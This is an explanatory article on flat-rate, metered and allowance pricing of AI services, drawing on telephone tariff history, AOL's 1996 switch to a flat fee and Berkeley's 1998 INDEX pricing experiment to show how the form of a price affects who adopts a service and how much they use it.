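# Flat-rate and metered pricing of AI access, and who ends up using capable models

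## How flat fees, meters and allowances work

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, charge either a fixed monthly fee or a price for each unit of use. Many plans mix the two, and since 2025 a good number of AI companies have moved from fixed fees towards charges that rise with use. Telephone companies, online services and mobile networks faced the same choice decades earlier, and most of the careful evidence on how it affects customers comes from them. The way a company charges, apart from how much, can change who takes up a service, how much they use it and which quality of service they get.

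### The forms a price can take

A flat rate is a fee per period that does not change with use. Under metered pricing, also called usage-based pricing, the customer pays for each unit, such as a minute of a phone call or a gigabyte of data. A three-part tariff combines a fixed fee, an allowance (the amount of use the fee covers) and a price for each unit beyond the allowance. The cap is the limit of the allowance. Some plans don't sell use beyond the cap, so a customer who reaches it has to wait for the next period or use a slower or weaker service. A free tier is an allowance with no fee.

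Allowances are now the most common form of pricing among AI products with public prices. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, classified the price pages of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's 2026 list of leading AI firms. Of the 29 products with public prices, 16 were flat subscriptions with a usage quota. Another 23 products had no public price, so the share across the whole list is unknown.

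These forms differ in their marginal price, which is what the user pays for one more unit of use. The marginal price is zero on a flat rate and the same for every unit on a simple meter. On a three-part tariff, it is zero up to the cap and then jumps. However, a customer who expects to hit the cap has reason to treat the units below it as costing something too, and economists call this cost the shadow price.

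Adoption, the number of people who use a service at all, depends mainly on whether a month of the service is worth the fee. Intensity, how much each of them uses it, depends mainly on the marginal price. A change of tariff can raise one and lower the other. Because light users account for little of the traffic, a service can lose many of them while its total use goes up.

Odlyzko (2000), in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, surveyed pricing from the post to the early web and concluded that even tiny usage charges cut use substantially. In most of the United States, households paid a flat monthly fee for unlimited local calls throughout the 20th century, while Western Europe was just beginning to bring back flat-rate local calls in 1997. That year Americans spent 36.9 minutes a day on the phone per person, against 12.7 in the United Kingdom and 10.6 in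 France, though the industry's revenue was only a little higher as a share of the economy (2.86% in the US, 2.51% in the UK). The comparison is suggestive at best, because countries differ in much besides their phone tariffs. Swedes, for example, talked for 20.7 minutes a day, about twice as long as the French.

The form of a price is the rule that links use to the bill, and its level is how high the numbers in that rule are. Most price changes alter both. A company that replaces a $20 fee with a meter also has to pick a rate, so if use then falls, the cause may be the meter or just a high rate. To judge what a change of form did, one needs to know who started or stopped using the service, how much use changed, who paid for whom, and what else changed at the same time.

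### An example with three users

Suppose an AI service has three possible customers, who want it to do 10, 40 and 200 tasks a month. Half of each customer's tasks are worth $1 each, and the other half $0.20 each. Having all their tasks done is therefore worth $6 a month to the light user, $24 to the middle user and $120 to the heavy user.

At a flat rate of $20, the light user does not subscribe. The other two do, and since each extra task costs them nothing, they do every task they want, 240 in all. The provider takes in $40. At a metered price of $0.50 a task, all three use the service, but each does only the tasks worth $1. They do 5, 20 and 100 tasks, 125 in all, and the provider's revenue is $62.50. Metering increases the number of users from two to three and cuts total use by nearly half.

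The better price for users and the provider together is the one with the larger total surplus, which is the value of the tasks to the users minus the provider's cost of doing them. Payments don't affect total surplus, since each dollar a user pays is a dollar the provider receives. If a task costs the provider $0.10, the flat rate yields $144 of value at a cost of $24, a surplus of $120. The meter yields $125 of value at a cost of $12.50, a smaller surplus of $112.50. If a task costs $0.30, the meter has the larger surplus, $87.50 compared with $72 for the flat rate.

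The ranking flips because of the 120 tasks, worth $0.20 each, that the middle and heavy users do only when an extra task is free to them. Each one adds ten cents of surplus if it costs $0.10 to serve and loses ten cents if it costs $0.30. The flat rate also loses the five $1 tasks that the light user does only on the meter. The two prices tie when a task costs about 16.5 cents. The $20 fee shuts out the light user whatever a task costs, so the flat rate can produce the larger total surplus and still leave a third of the possible users with nothing.

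The example also contains a cross-subsidy, in which light users on a flat rate pay part of the cost of serving heavy users. At $0.30 a task, the middle and heavy users each pay $20, but they cost $12 and $60 to serve. The middle user's spare $8 covers a fifth of the heavy user's $40 shortfall, and the provider loses the other $32. At $0.10 a task, the heavy user costs exactly $20, so there is no cross-subsidy.

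People have long complained that flat rates make light users subsidize heavy ones. Odlyzko recounts that a 1905 investigation of New York City's telephones found unlimited service "unjust to small users", and that in 1999 the network engineer Pravin Varaiya objected that the 20% of internet users who made 80% of the traffic were being subsidized by the rest. Flat rates survived both complaints, in Odlyzko's view, because people dislike surprise bills and thinking about the cost of each small act, and will pay extra to avoid both. Choosing a flat rate when a metered plan would have cost less is called flat-rate bias.

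The example can also separate the effect of the form of pricing from the effect of its level. At the flat rate, 240 tasks for $40 is just under 17 cents a task, so the 50-cent meter tripled the average price. A 17-cent meter would have brought in all three users and all 250 tasks, so the whole fall in use came from the level. If the lesser tasks were worth $0.10 instead of $0.20, the flat rate would still produce 240 tasks but the 17-cent meter would produce 125, and that fall would come from the form alone. At the same average price, a meter removes the tasks that are worth less to the user than the rate.

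Two further tariffs, with the original task values, show how allowances behave.

| Price | Who joins | Tasks a month | Revenue | Surplus if a task costs $0.10 | Surplus if a task costs $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $20 | Middle, heavy | 240 | $40.00 | $120.00 | $72.00 |
| $0.50 a task | All three | 125 | $62.50 | $112.50 | $87.50 |
| $20 with 100 tasks, then $0.50 each | Middle, heavy | 140 | $40.00 | $110.00 | $82.00 |
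| Flat $20, or 10 tasks free | All three | 220 | $20.00 | $114.00 | $70.00 |

The three-part tariff leads the heavy user to cut low-value tasks, provided they save the allowance for the tasks that matter, and does not affect the middle user. The free tier brings in the light user, but it also gives the middle user a reason to stop paying. Ten free tasks worth $1 each leave the middle user $10 better off, while paying $20 for 40 tasks worth $24 in total leaves them only $4 better off.

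### Tokens, the API, subscriptions and credits

AI companies meter use in tokens, which are pieces of text, usually parts of words. In English, a token averages about four characters, and 75 words make roughly 100 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Customers pay one rate for input tokens, the text they send to the model, and usually a higher one for output tokens, the text the model produces. Output includes the reasoning tokens that some models generate before the answer. Customers pay for these even though they aren't part of the answer, so a short reply can be expensive.

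Token prices apply mostly to the API (application programming interface), which other software uses to call a model. Ordinary chatbot users rarely pay them, and instead buy a subscription with a monthly fee and usage limits. Usage credits, which are prepaid and spent at token prices, link the two systems and turn the subscription into a three-part tariff. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, a subscriber who reaches one of the plan's limits can continue at standard API rates until the balance runs out or the bill reaches a monthly ceiling the subscriber has set.

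The same work can cost very different amounts under a flat fee and a meter. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to turn mathematical papers into proofs that a computer can check. They spent about $1,200 on subscriptions over six months. At API rates, the work on seven papers would have cost $13,681, more than eleven times as much. API rates include a profit margin, though, so the gap overstates any loss Anthropic may have made on them.

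### What one more task costs to serve

A network operator spends most of its money on cables, masts and switches before anyone makes a call. While the network has spare capacity, carrying one more gigabyte costs almost nothing, but at busy hours one person's traffic slows everyone else's. Odlyzko expected flat rates to last partly because of these high fixed costs, since a provider in a growing market gains by encouraging use. Gupta notes that ordinary software is similar, because one more user adds little cost once a company has written it, and a fee per user works well enough. But an AI model computes every answer afresh on expensive chips, and each token takes some of their time.

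The amount of computing also varies enormously with the task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems from real projects, four times each. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves in many steps by opening files, running code and trying again. On average, each of these tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a model about code.

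Most of the tokens an agent processes are text it has already read, because at every step it sends the model the whole history of the task so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a task of 50 steps contains 100,000 tokens of new text, but the model takes in 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens, so the input alone comes to $12.75. Caching, which lets the model reuse text it has already processed at a tenth of the price, brings that down to about $1.85. A 75-word question with a 300-word answer comes to about one cent at the same rates if the model does no hidden reasoning. These are the prices users are charged, but the provider's own costs very probably also differ by a large factor between the two tasks.

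Under a flat fee, users don't see how much more some requests cost to serve than others. GitHub (2026) said it was moving Copilot, its coding assistant, to usage-based billing because a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the customer the same, and GitHub had absorbed much of the rising expense.

Unlike a phone caller, who knows roughly what ten more minutes will cost, someone who gives an agent a task knows the price of a token but has little idea how many the task will use. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on one problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. The models' own forecasts were at most moderately correlated with actual use (0.39 or lower) and underestimated it. A cautious user on a meter may well avoid tasks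 that would have been cheap.

The provider also has some control over the quantity of computation. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) models a firm that can generate few or many candidate answers before it returns one. Each extra candidate brings in revenue if customers pay by the token, but adds only computing costs if the price is fixed. Metering therefore tends to lead to more computation than a fixed price, the reverse of the three-user example, in which users choose the quantity. In both cases, the price form that leads to more computation gives higher welfare only if the extra computation is worth more than it costs. The paper compares the two forms at equal average charges on a reference workload, which separates the effect of the price form from that of the price level, as few real price changes do. Its numbers are based on 106 programming tasks and the tariffs of three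 model deployments, and the results depend on how much users value a correct answer.

### Paying for a stronger or a weaker model

AI providers sell models of different strengths at the same time. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable generally available model for technical work, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its small model costs one-eightieth as much, $0.10 and $0.50, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* by the programmer Willison (2026). The comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently. Willison found that the same long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new small model as on the one it replaced, which raises the price of the prompt even if the rate per token stays the same.

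Subscription plans also differ in which models they include. On Anthropic's consumer plans in late 2026, free users could use neither Fable nor Opus, the next model down. The basic paid plan's allowance covered Opus, but subscribers could use Fable only through usage credits. An extra Opus request cost them nothing until they reached their limit, while an extra Fable request cost the full API price.

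A price like that may change which model does the work without changing the number of users or the amount of use. Suppose a weaker model in the three-user example could handle the 20-cent tasks for 5 cents each, but couldn't handle the $1 tasks. With the stronger model still at 50 cents, all three users would join and do all 250 tasks, more than under the flat rate, and half the work would go to the weaker model.

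## AOL's switch from hourly charges to a flat fee in 1996

### Measured and unlimited telephone calls

Around 1900, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the largest phone company in the United States, preferred to charge for each call. Its president, Frederick Fish, thought customers mainly valued being connected, and that each new subscriber made the telephone more useful to everyone else. He therefore expected a low joining fee plus a charge for each call to bring in the most subscribers. Nix and Gabel (1993), in *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition*, traced this reasoning through the company's archives. They point out that Fish could instead have measured the network's value by the connections people made on it, and a flat rate brings the most calls from a given number of subscribers.

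Fish had a good case in the big cities. Operators connected each call by hand, so each extra call cost the company money. In *The History of the Telephone*, Herbert Casson wrote that New York's flat rate had climbed to $240 and was "shutting out the small users". By Odlyzko's figures, that rate was about half of an average household's income.

Customers nevertheless disliked metered pricing. When AT&T replaced flat rates with measured service in Rochester, New York, in November 1886, nearly all its subscribers there gave up their telephones. The city had almost no phone service for 18 months, until the company brought flat rates back. After AT&T's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, new companies entered the market with flat rates. Nix and Gabel found that across 25 large cities in 1912, the share of AT&T's customers on measured service was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each percentage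 point of the market its rivals held. AT&T had installed only 270,000 telephones by the end of its monopoly, and thirteen years later it and its rivals served 6 million subscribers. Flat rates don't fully explain that growth, because the rivals also charged less and AT&T had neglected small towns.

Britain moved the other way in 1920, when its Post Office, which ran the telephones at a loss, began charging for local calls. Odlyzko reports that calls per line fell by about a third and then declined slowly for years, while the number of lines kept growing. The average should fall somewhat, since metered pricing attracts people who make few calls. But the total number of calls also fell, so existing subscribers must have cut back or left. This fits Fish's prediction of more subscribers and fewer calls, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the drop began before the charges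 did and nobody knows how many lines Britain would have added under the old tariff.

The Bell System, AT&T's group of local phone companies, ran larger trials in the 1970s. It usually offered customers three plans, from a cheap one with a few calls included to an expensive one with unlimited calls. In *Fixed fee versus unit pricing for information goods*, Fishburn, Odlyzko and Siders give an example in which customers could pay $7.50 a month for unlimited calls, or $5 for 50 calls and five cents for each additional call. Anyone making fewer than 100 calls would have saved money on the second plan. Yet over half of the customers who made fewer than 50 calls usually took the flat rate, which at those prices meant paying $2.50 a month more than they needed to. Among people who made practically no calls, the share was typically over 60%, according to Odlyzko. Habit probably explains some of this,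 since these customers were keeping the plan they already had. But the preference for flat rates was strong enough that some states passed laws to stop phone companies from withdrawing them.

### AOL's new plan

America Online (AOL) sold email, chat rooms, news and access to the internet. Members' computers connected by dialing AOL's modems, which carried data over phone lines. Online services at the time commonly charged by the hour. In February 1995 AOL's competitor CompuServe charged $9.95 a month for basic services and $4.80 an hour for others, according to a price list in Odlyzko's *NGN Services Pricing and the Virtues of Simplicity*.

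Internet providers disagreed about whether hourly charges would last. Some thought unlimited plans, sold at a premium, would settle customers' complaints about their bills, though nobody yet knew how to set the premium. Others expected new users to learn to keep track of their time online, and AOL's quick growth while charging for time, recounted in the online newsletter Tedium (2020), supported their view. But the World Wide Web made the internet easy to use without a service like AOL, and a direct connection generally cost about $20 a month with no limit on hours. That competition forced AOL to offer a flat rate too, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Overloaded AOL Offers Users Refunds*.

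Under AOL's old plan, a three-part tariff, members paid $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour. The new plan cost $19.95 a month for unlimited use, or less for members who paid a year or two in advance. CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996) reported that AOL would move members to the new plan automatically unless they asked to keep the old one within 90 days of December 1. Consumer groups called this misleading. Steve Case, AOL's chairman, had mentioned the automatic switch only far down in his letter to members.

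The two plans cost the same at about 8.4 hours a month, or 17 minutes a day. The average member was online for 14 minutes a day in the third quarter of 1996, which would have cost about $16 a month on the old plan. A member with average use would therefore pay nearly $4 more unless that use changed, and a member who used five hours a month or less would pay twice as much as before.

AOL customers' habits changed quickly after the switch. Odlyzko's history of communications gives the average time per AOL customer by quarter, along with figures for home internet users in France, who still paid for the phone call by the minute.

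| Period | AOL, minutes per customer per day | France, minutes per user per day | French users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 1996 (France: September) | 14 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Third quarter 1997 (France: September) | 40 | 15 | 0.40 |
| First quarter 1998 (France: January) | 46 | 14 | 0.54 |
| First quarter 1999 (France: January) | 55 | 17 | 1.28 |
| First quarter 2000 (France: January) | 64 | 16 | 3.03 |

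AOL's average had already reached 31 minutes in the first quarter of 1997 and was 41 by the end of that year. Odlyzko thinks it would have tripled even sooner if AOL had had enough modems.

Time online in France also nearly doubled in the first year, without a flat rate, so some of AOL's growth probably came from the web getting more interesting. But France had only 150,000 users at the start, and so small a group may not be typical. The comparison is better evidence for the flat rate's effect after 1997, when AOL's average rose by more than half and the French average hardly changed. Even then, rapid growth in users may have held down the French average, since latecomers to a technology tend to use it less than enthusiasts do. The French also had Minitel, an older national online service, for simple tasks like looking things up.

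Other sellers saw similar jumps. When customers of Lexis-Nexis, a database of legal documents and news, switched from metered charges to a negotiated annual fee, their use rose 2.5 times on average. But the firms that chose to switch may have been the ones that planned to use it more.

AOL's new plan also changed how much customers paid. Someone online for 41 minutes a day would have paid about $56 a month on the old plan, and the flat fee cut that bill by almost two thirds. A lower hourly charge would also have raised use, and AOL's averages can't separate the effect of the lower price from the effect of ending hourly charges. For this reason, researchers in Berkeley varied the price of internet use experimentally in 1998. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, alleged that AOL had also overbilled metered customers by adding 15 seconds to each session and then rounding up to the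 next minute, so that a session of 2 minutes and 46 seconds was billed as four minutes.

### Busy signals and refunds

AOL had about 8 million members in January 1997, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, but most of that growth came under the hourly charges. Half a million people joined in December 1996, the first month of the flat fee. The average net gain over the year was somewhat over 300,000 a month, but the December figure doesn't subtract the people who left. AOL was also advertising heavily. The flat fee may have sped up adoption, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it increased how much members used the service.

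AOL's network could not handle the demand. Carlin (1997), in *Web firm caught in popularity net*, reported that only 3.5% of subscribers could be online at once. Average use of 31 minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, would have put about 2.2% of them online at any moment. But people wanted to connect in the evening, and because local calls in the US were almost free, those who got through had little reason to hang up. Many members heard only a busy signal. CompuServe ran a television advertisement that showed a blank screen, played a busy signal, and gave a phone number that spelled "NOT BUSY".

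The attorneys general of about three dozen states threatened to sue for consumer fraud, and AOL settled with them at the end of January. Members could claim refunds for December and January, ranging from the full fee for those connected for less than two hours a month to a quarter of it for those connected for 8 to 15 hours, or they could take a free month instead. AOL agreed to stop nearly all advertising in February and to make it easier to cancel. Estimates of the refunds' cost ranged from $25 million to $65 million. AOL had also announced that it would spend $350 million on expanding the network, or about $44 per member, which was more than two months of the new fee.

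The change hurt people who used AOL little. Those on the new plan paid the same $19.95 as members who were online for hours every evening. They also got the same busy signals, as did members who had stayed on a metered plan and had done nothing to cause the surge. WRAL's *AG Announces Agreement with AOL* lists subscribers to the $9.95 and $4.95 metered plans among those who could claim refunds. The refund scale partly made up for this by returning the most money to those who had connected least, whether busy signals or lack of interest had kept them offline.

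The membership total does not show how many light users asked for the old plan, paid the higher fee or left. It kept growing, so AOL gained more members than it lost, but heavier users could have replaced many light ones. That would also have raised the average time online, though it could hardly have been the only reason the average doubled between September and January.

AOL had resisted the flat rate because it feared that use would rise. By February 2000 it was boasting that the average member spent more than an hour a day online, and it planned to triple that within five years. Mobile phone use also rose sharply after 1998, when AT&T Wireless began selling large blocks of minutes for a fixed fee, with no extra charge for long-distance calls. Other carriers had to copy the plan. Odlyzko (2014), in *Will Smart Pricing Finally Take Off?*, still argues for flat rates on wired networks, where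 capacity grows so fast that carriers need more traffic to fill it. He expects wireless companies to keep restricting use, because radio can carry much less than people would like to send. AOL's shortage was on a wired network, and it could fix it by buying modems.

### Why people choose a flat rate that costs them more

Before the switch, Case heard from a member who said the hourly charges were cheating her. He looked up her use and found that she would pay more at the $19.95 flat rate. "I don't care," she told him. Her preference is an example of flat-rate bias, and researchers who studied the Bell trials found three main causes for it. A flat rate insures people against a large bill, such as when a son home from college spends the night on the phone. People also overestimate how much they use a service. And under metered pricing they have to keep deciding whether each call is worth the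 money, which is a nuisance and leads them to call less.

Odlyzko considers insurance the most important. He cites Mueller and Schement's study of poor households in Camden, New Jersey, which found that fear of large bills was a major reason many had cable television but no telephone. If so, metered pricing can keep out the people Fish hoped to attract with a low entry fee, because they can afford the fee but fear the bills that might follow.

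The bias is hard to measure because people make more calls when calls are free, so pricing those calls at the metered rate overstates what they would have spent on a metered plan. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, dealt with this by modeling a household's choice of plan together with the number, length and timing of its calls. They used 1984 data from 434 Pennsylvania households, which could choose from up to five plans, two measured and three flat. Bierlaire (2017), in *Residential Telephone Services*, reports that the average monthly cost was $11.49 for the standard measured plan and $14.82 for unlimited calls in the local area. Households tended to prefer flat rates to measured service, and flat rates over a larger area to those over a smaller one.

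A later American study by Kridel, Lehman and Weisman (1993) found the bias on a large scale. In that study, 93% of customers had chosen a flat rate, and nearly 65% of them would have saved money on measured service. Only 10% of those on measured service would have saved money by switching to the flat rate.

In *Paying too much and being happy about it*, Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) used the billing records of 10,882 customers of a European internet provider that offered a flat rate and two plans with allowances, one small and one larger. They report in *Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice* that 28% of the flat-rate customers would have paid less over three months on one of the other plans. More than half of the customers who had picked too big a plan paid at least double what they needed to. Only about 6% of those on the smallest plan would have saved by taking a bigger one.

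Lambrecht and Skiera also surveyed 941 of the customers about their reasons. Insurance and overestimation both played a part, and so did what they call the taxi-meter effect, where people enjoy a service less while they can feel the cost running up. Only overestimation is a mistake. Customers may reasonably pay for insurance or to avoid the taxi-meter effect, so the overpayment is an upper limit on what flat-rate customers lose. Consistent with this, customers who overpaid on a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave the company than those on the right plan, while customers who overpaid because their plan was too small left at several times the normal rate.

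The evidence from Kentucky is different. In 1986 the state regulator had South Central Bell, a local phone company, try out measured service. Customers in Louisville could keep their flat rate of $18.70 a month or pay $14.02 for a measured plan that included $5 worth of calls. A household that went over the $5 had to pay for all of its calls, so its bill came to more than $19 and the flat rate would have been cheaper. Miravete (2000), in *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, found that most of those who chose the flat rate were heavy users for whom it was the cheaper plan. People forecast their own calls poorly (the correlation between expected and actual numbers was 0.34), but those who made the largest errors were mostly heavy users, who tended to choose the flat rate anyway.

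Miravete also ruled out risk aversion as a reason for choosing the flat rate in Louisville, which conflicts with the insurance explanation. But people there could lose only a few dollars a month on local calls, whereas an AOL member who lost track of time could run up a bill several times the basic fee. A later study by Miravete found that 6% to 12% of flat-rate customers had chosen the wrong plan, compared with 62% to 67% of those on measured service. The Louisville tariff made it easy to choose measured service by mistake, because one call too many wiped out the saving.

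Many of the people who had chosen the wrong plan switched within three months, saving about $5 a month on average. Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2014), in *Consumer Inertia, Choice Dependence, and Learning from Experience*, also concluded that such mistakes are not permanent, even when little money is at stake. Learning may also explain some of the bias. Goettler and Clay (2011), in *Tariff Choice with Consumer Learning and Switching Costs*, showed that people who are still learning how much they will use a new product can end up on flat rates that are too big for them without misjudging anything. But in *Cellular Service Demand*, a study of mobile phone plans, Grubb and Osborne found that customers learned about their own use and switched plans, but still made predictable mistakes and lost track of how many free minutes they had left.

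How fast people learn depends on the plan they start with. A metered bill shows customers what their use costs, so they can compare it with the flat fee. A flat bill is the same every month, so customers have to work out for themselves what a meter would have charged. Miravete found that the two groups learned at different speeds, and among Lambrecht and Skiera's customers the flat-rate bias lasted over five months, while the opposite bias seldom did. AOL put its light users on the flat plan, where a mistake is harder to notice, and after the 90 days they could no longer go back to the old one.

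## The Berkeley experiment that varied the price of internet use, 1998

The Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX) at the University of California, Berkeley, began in April 1998. It sold home internet access to about 70 students, faculty and staff, who paid with their own money. Because the researchers set the prices, the experiment could show how people respond to a small charge, which AOL's switch could not.

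### How the experiment worked

In the experiment, as Clark (1999) describes it in *Internet Resource Management and Pricing*, subjects connected over ISDN, digital phone lines that could carry up to 128 kilobits per second (kbps). They chose from a menu of speeds, each with its own price, and could switch at any time, even mid-session. A meter on the screen showed how much they were spending.

A connection at 8 kbps was free throughout, but it had little more than a quarter of the speed of the 28.8 kbps modems that many homes used at the time. A 50-kilobyte web page takes 50 seconds to arrive at 8 kbps and about 3 seconds at 128 kbps. A short email takes a few seconds at most at either speed.

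The researchers ran a series of trials lasting six to ten weeks each. *Effects of Pricing on Internet User Behavior* (Altmann, Rupp and Varaiya, 2000) compared five of them. These trials charged for time, data volume or both, or let subjects pay a flat fee to avoid metered charges. In the trial that charged by volume, the first week was free. For the next six weeks, the researchers varied the price at random between 0.1 and 20 cents per megabyte (MB).

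In the telephone and AOL evidence, heavy users tend to choose flat rates, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of price on use. INDEX avoided this problem by assigning prices at random. A subject's price in a given week was unrelated to how much that person liked the internet, so a difference in use between two prices comes from the prices, apart from chance. The free week is a weaker point of comparison because it came first for everyone. Subjects had a new, fast line to explore, and anyone who knew that charges were coming had a reason to download things early.

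### Paying by the megabyte and by the minute

According to Clark's summary, Edell and Varaiya (1999) found in *Providing Internet Access* that a small charge per megabyte, which came to about $3 a month, reduced network traffic by 35%.

Odlyzko obtained the raw data for 56 subjects and looked at what happened at the lowest prices. The last two columns below show what subjects paid and what they would have paid if they had kept up their free-week use, both calculated from the middle of each price band.

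| Price per MB | Average use, MB a week | Approximate weekly bill | Bill for 193 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 193 | $0 | $0 |
| Up to 1 cent | 143 | $0.72 | $0.97 |
| 1 to 2 cents | 64 | $0.96 | $2.90 |

In the cheapest band, subjects gave up 50 MB a week to save about 25 cents. Raising the price above 2 cents reduced use much less.

The first drop in the table, from 193 to 143 MB, is less certain than the second, to 64 MB. Each price band contains only about 14 subject-weeks (one subject's use in one week), and Odlyzko says the experimental error was substantial. One person downloading an extra 700 MB in one of those weeks would have raised the band's average by 50 MB, which is enough to explain the first drop but not the second.

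Under per-minute pricing, someone who loads a page in three seconds and reads it for two minutes pays almost entirely for reading time. Beckert (2000), in *Estimation of Stochastic Preferences*, calls the part of a session beyond what the data transfer needs "convenience time", and treats it as something people buy because it lets them fetch the next page without reconnecting. INDEX users could get it for free by switching to 8 kbps. Per-byte pricing doesn't charge for reading, so it gives people less reason to switch and more reason to skip large files.

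The economist Hal Varian also found that most subjects would pay no more than two cents a minute, or $1.20 an hour, for the time a faster connection saved them. A 2016 Brookings chapter on broadband calls this Varian's most surprising result. Varian attributed it to delays elsewhere on the internet, which canceled some of the benefit of a fast line, and to how few applications needed one. For users who value speed this little, a free slow service is a good substitute for a metered fast one.

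The per-minute charge on fast speeds gave INDEX subjects a reason to switch to a slower connection, but not to log off. AOL members could avoid the hourly charge only by logging off. Some chatbot companies now offer an option similar to INDEX's by letting users who reach their limit on a stronger model continue on a weaker one.

### Whether the lost traffic was waste

Edell and Varaiya concluded that flat rates waste resources, make light users subsidize heavy ones and slow the spread of broadband. They proposed that internet providers sell several speeds on demand at prices based on cost, and expected customers to pay less and providers to earn more.

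The researchers argue that flat rates cause waste because subscribers use capacity they hardly value and give it up as soon as they are charged a little for it. They found that the waste was particularly large when they measured use by connection time, since a flat-rate subscriber has no reason to disconnect or choose a slower speed while reading.

Whether that is waste depends on what the unused connection costs. Each member online with a dial-up service like AOL's occupied a modem, and according to Odlyzko, maintaining modems was the most expensive part of running such a service. On cable or DSL, which are always connected, extra use can cost the provider almost nothing. Camp and Gideon, in *Limits To Certainty in QoS Pricing and Bandwidth*, note that sending data over an uncongested network adds no cost. INDEX's prices didn't depend on congestion, so some of the traffic they discouraged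 would have cost nothing to carry. The experiment can't show how much.

Whether light users subsidize heavy ones also depends on the provider's costs, because a heavy user who costs almost nothing extra to serve adds little to what others pay. Light users might pay less with metered pricing, but they would then have to worry about the cost of each use.

Edell and Varaiya's argument about quality is stronger. If a provider sells fast access only for a high flat fee, people who want it occasionally won't buy it and will use the slow service for everything. With metered pricing, they could pay for ten minutes of fast access. Clark reports that INDEX subjects used more than one speed when several were available. Beckert found that a user's preferences changed considerably between sessions, and that users often departed from their plans once online. A subscriber who has to choose one speed for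 the whole month can't make those adjustments.

### Whether people were avoiding the meter itself

Odlyzko thinks it more likely that the same data reflect people's dislike of being charged for each bit of use than that subjects valued so much of their traffic at almost nothing. The prices were low for the time. A typical household with a modem downloaded about 60 MB a month for a flat $20, or 33 cents per MB, which was more than the highest price in the experiment. At 2 cents per MB, subjects could have kept up their free-week use for only about $4 a week.

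Subjects' responses to the flat-fee option support this interpretation. Odlyzko, citing work by the INDEX researcher Karyen Chu, reports that subjects who could pay a flat fee instead of metered charges paid considerably more on average than they did under metered billing. Camp and Gideon, also drawing on Chu, report that subjects often chose the flat price in weeks when metered use would have cost them less, at least when that price was close to what the big internet providers charged for unlimited use. This looks like the flat-rate bias seen among telephone customers in the Bell trials.

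But the higher payments don't prove that people dislike meters, because the flat fee also bought them more use. Subjects facing 1.5 cents per MB paid about 96 cents a week for 64 MB, and might have used 193 MB without the meter. If they passed up the other 129 MB because each was worth less than 1.5 cents to them, those megabytes could still have been worth up to $1.94. Someone indifferent to meters might therefore have paid as much as $2.90 for an unlimited week, three times the metered bill. Paying "considerably more" could reflect either a dislike of meters or the value of the extra use, unless the difference was more than $1.94.

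Odlyzko expects people to prefer flat rates more strongly in ordinary life than they did in INDEX. Subjects could see their spending immediately and change their pricing plan every week, while a normal customer might not see a charge until the credit card bill arrived six weeks later. His argument holds for the fear of a large bill, which the on-screen meter would have reduced. But the meter may also have made each minute feel more expensive, like the taxi meter in Lambrecht and Skiera's study of internet customers. INDEX may therefore have understated how much people prefer flat rates because they fear a large bill, and overstated how much they prefer them because they dislike watching the charges add up.

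The two sides also disagreed about how flat rates affect the spread of broadband. Edell and Varaiya thought that high flat fees for fast service limited the number of subscribers, which left providers with less revenue and less reason to invest. Odlyzko expected flat rates to increase demand for broadband, because people who are online a lot are the most likely to want a faster connection. He also argued that each person's use makes the network more valuable to others, since that person is easier to reach and may put material online. INDEX could not test either prediction, because it gave all its subjects a fast line from the start and didn't cover the wider market.

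### A flat fee for basic service

Two members of the project, Chu and Altmann, took a middle position. In *Demand for different qualities of service for Internet access* (Chu and Altmann, 2000), they concluded from the first four trials that users prefer to pay a flat rate for basic service and have faster speeds available on demand. In *A Proposal for a Flexible Service Plan that is Attractive to Users* (Altmann and Chu, 2001), they argued that such a plan would also help providers limit their peak load.

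The plan removes the meter from ordinary use, as Odlyzko would want, and lets a light user buy speed for a few minutes, as Edell and Varaiya wanted. INDEX already had its main parts, a free slow connection and metered fast ones. Customers who rarely paid for more speed would mostly get whatever speed the provider chose for the basic service. At 8 kbps, they would have had about a quarter of a modem's speed. A provider that wanted to sell more fast minutes would have a reason to keep the basic service slow.

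### Who took part

The National Science Foundation gave Berkeley $772,156 for an experiment with 160 subjects, but fewer than 80 took part. In so small a group, a few people can strongly affect the average, especially since Chu and Altmann found that responses to price varied widely. The average fall in traffic may therefore describe few of the subjects well.

The subjects were also unusual in that they all belonged to a leading university in 1998, when many American households had never been online. Their 193 MB in the free week equals about 840 MB a month, 14 times Odlyzko's figure for a typical household with a modem. Some of that use came from the speed of the line and the novelty of a free week, but cable and DSL customers, who also had fast lines, typically downloaded only 300 to 600 MB a month. Heavy users have more low-value traffic to cut when they are charged, so the same price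 might have reduced an ordinary household's use by less.

The experiment can't show how the form of a price affects adoption. Everyone in it had already agreed to take part and had a connection, and the free service gave them no reason to leave when prices went up. A household that used email twice a week might have signed up for a metered service with no monthly fee and refused a $20 subscription, as AT&T's president Frederick Fish would have predicted. Or it might have avoided the metered service for fear of the bill. Camp and Gideon note that some people gave up their telephones because usage charges had left them with bills they couldn't pay. Berkeley's subjects didn't face that risk, because they could see each cent as they spent it and switch to a free connection.

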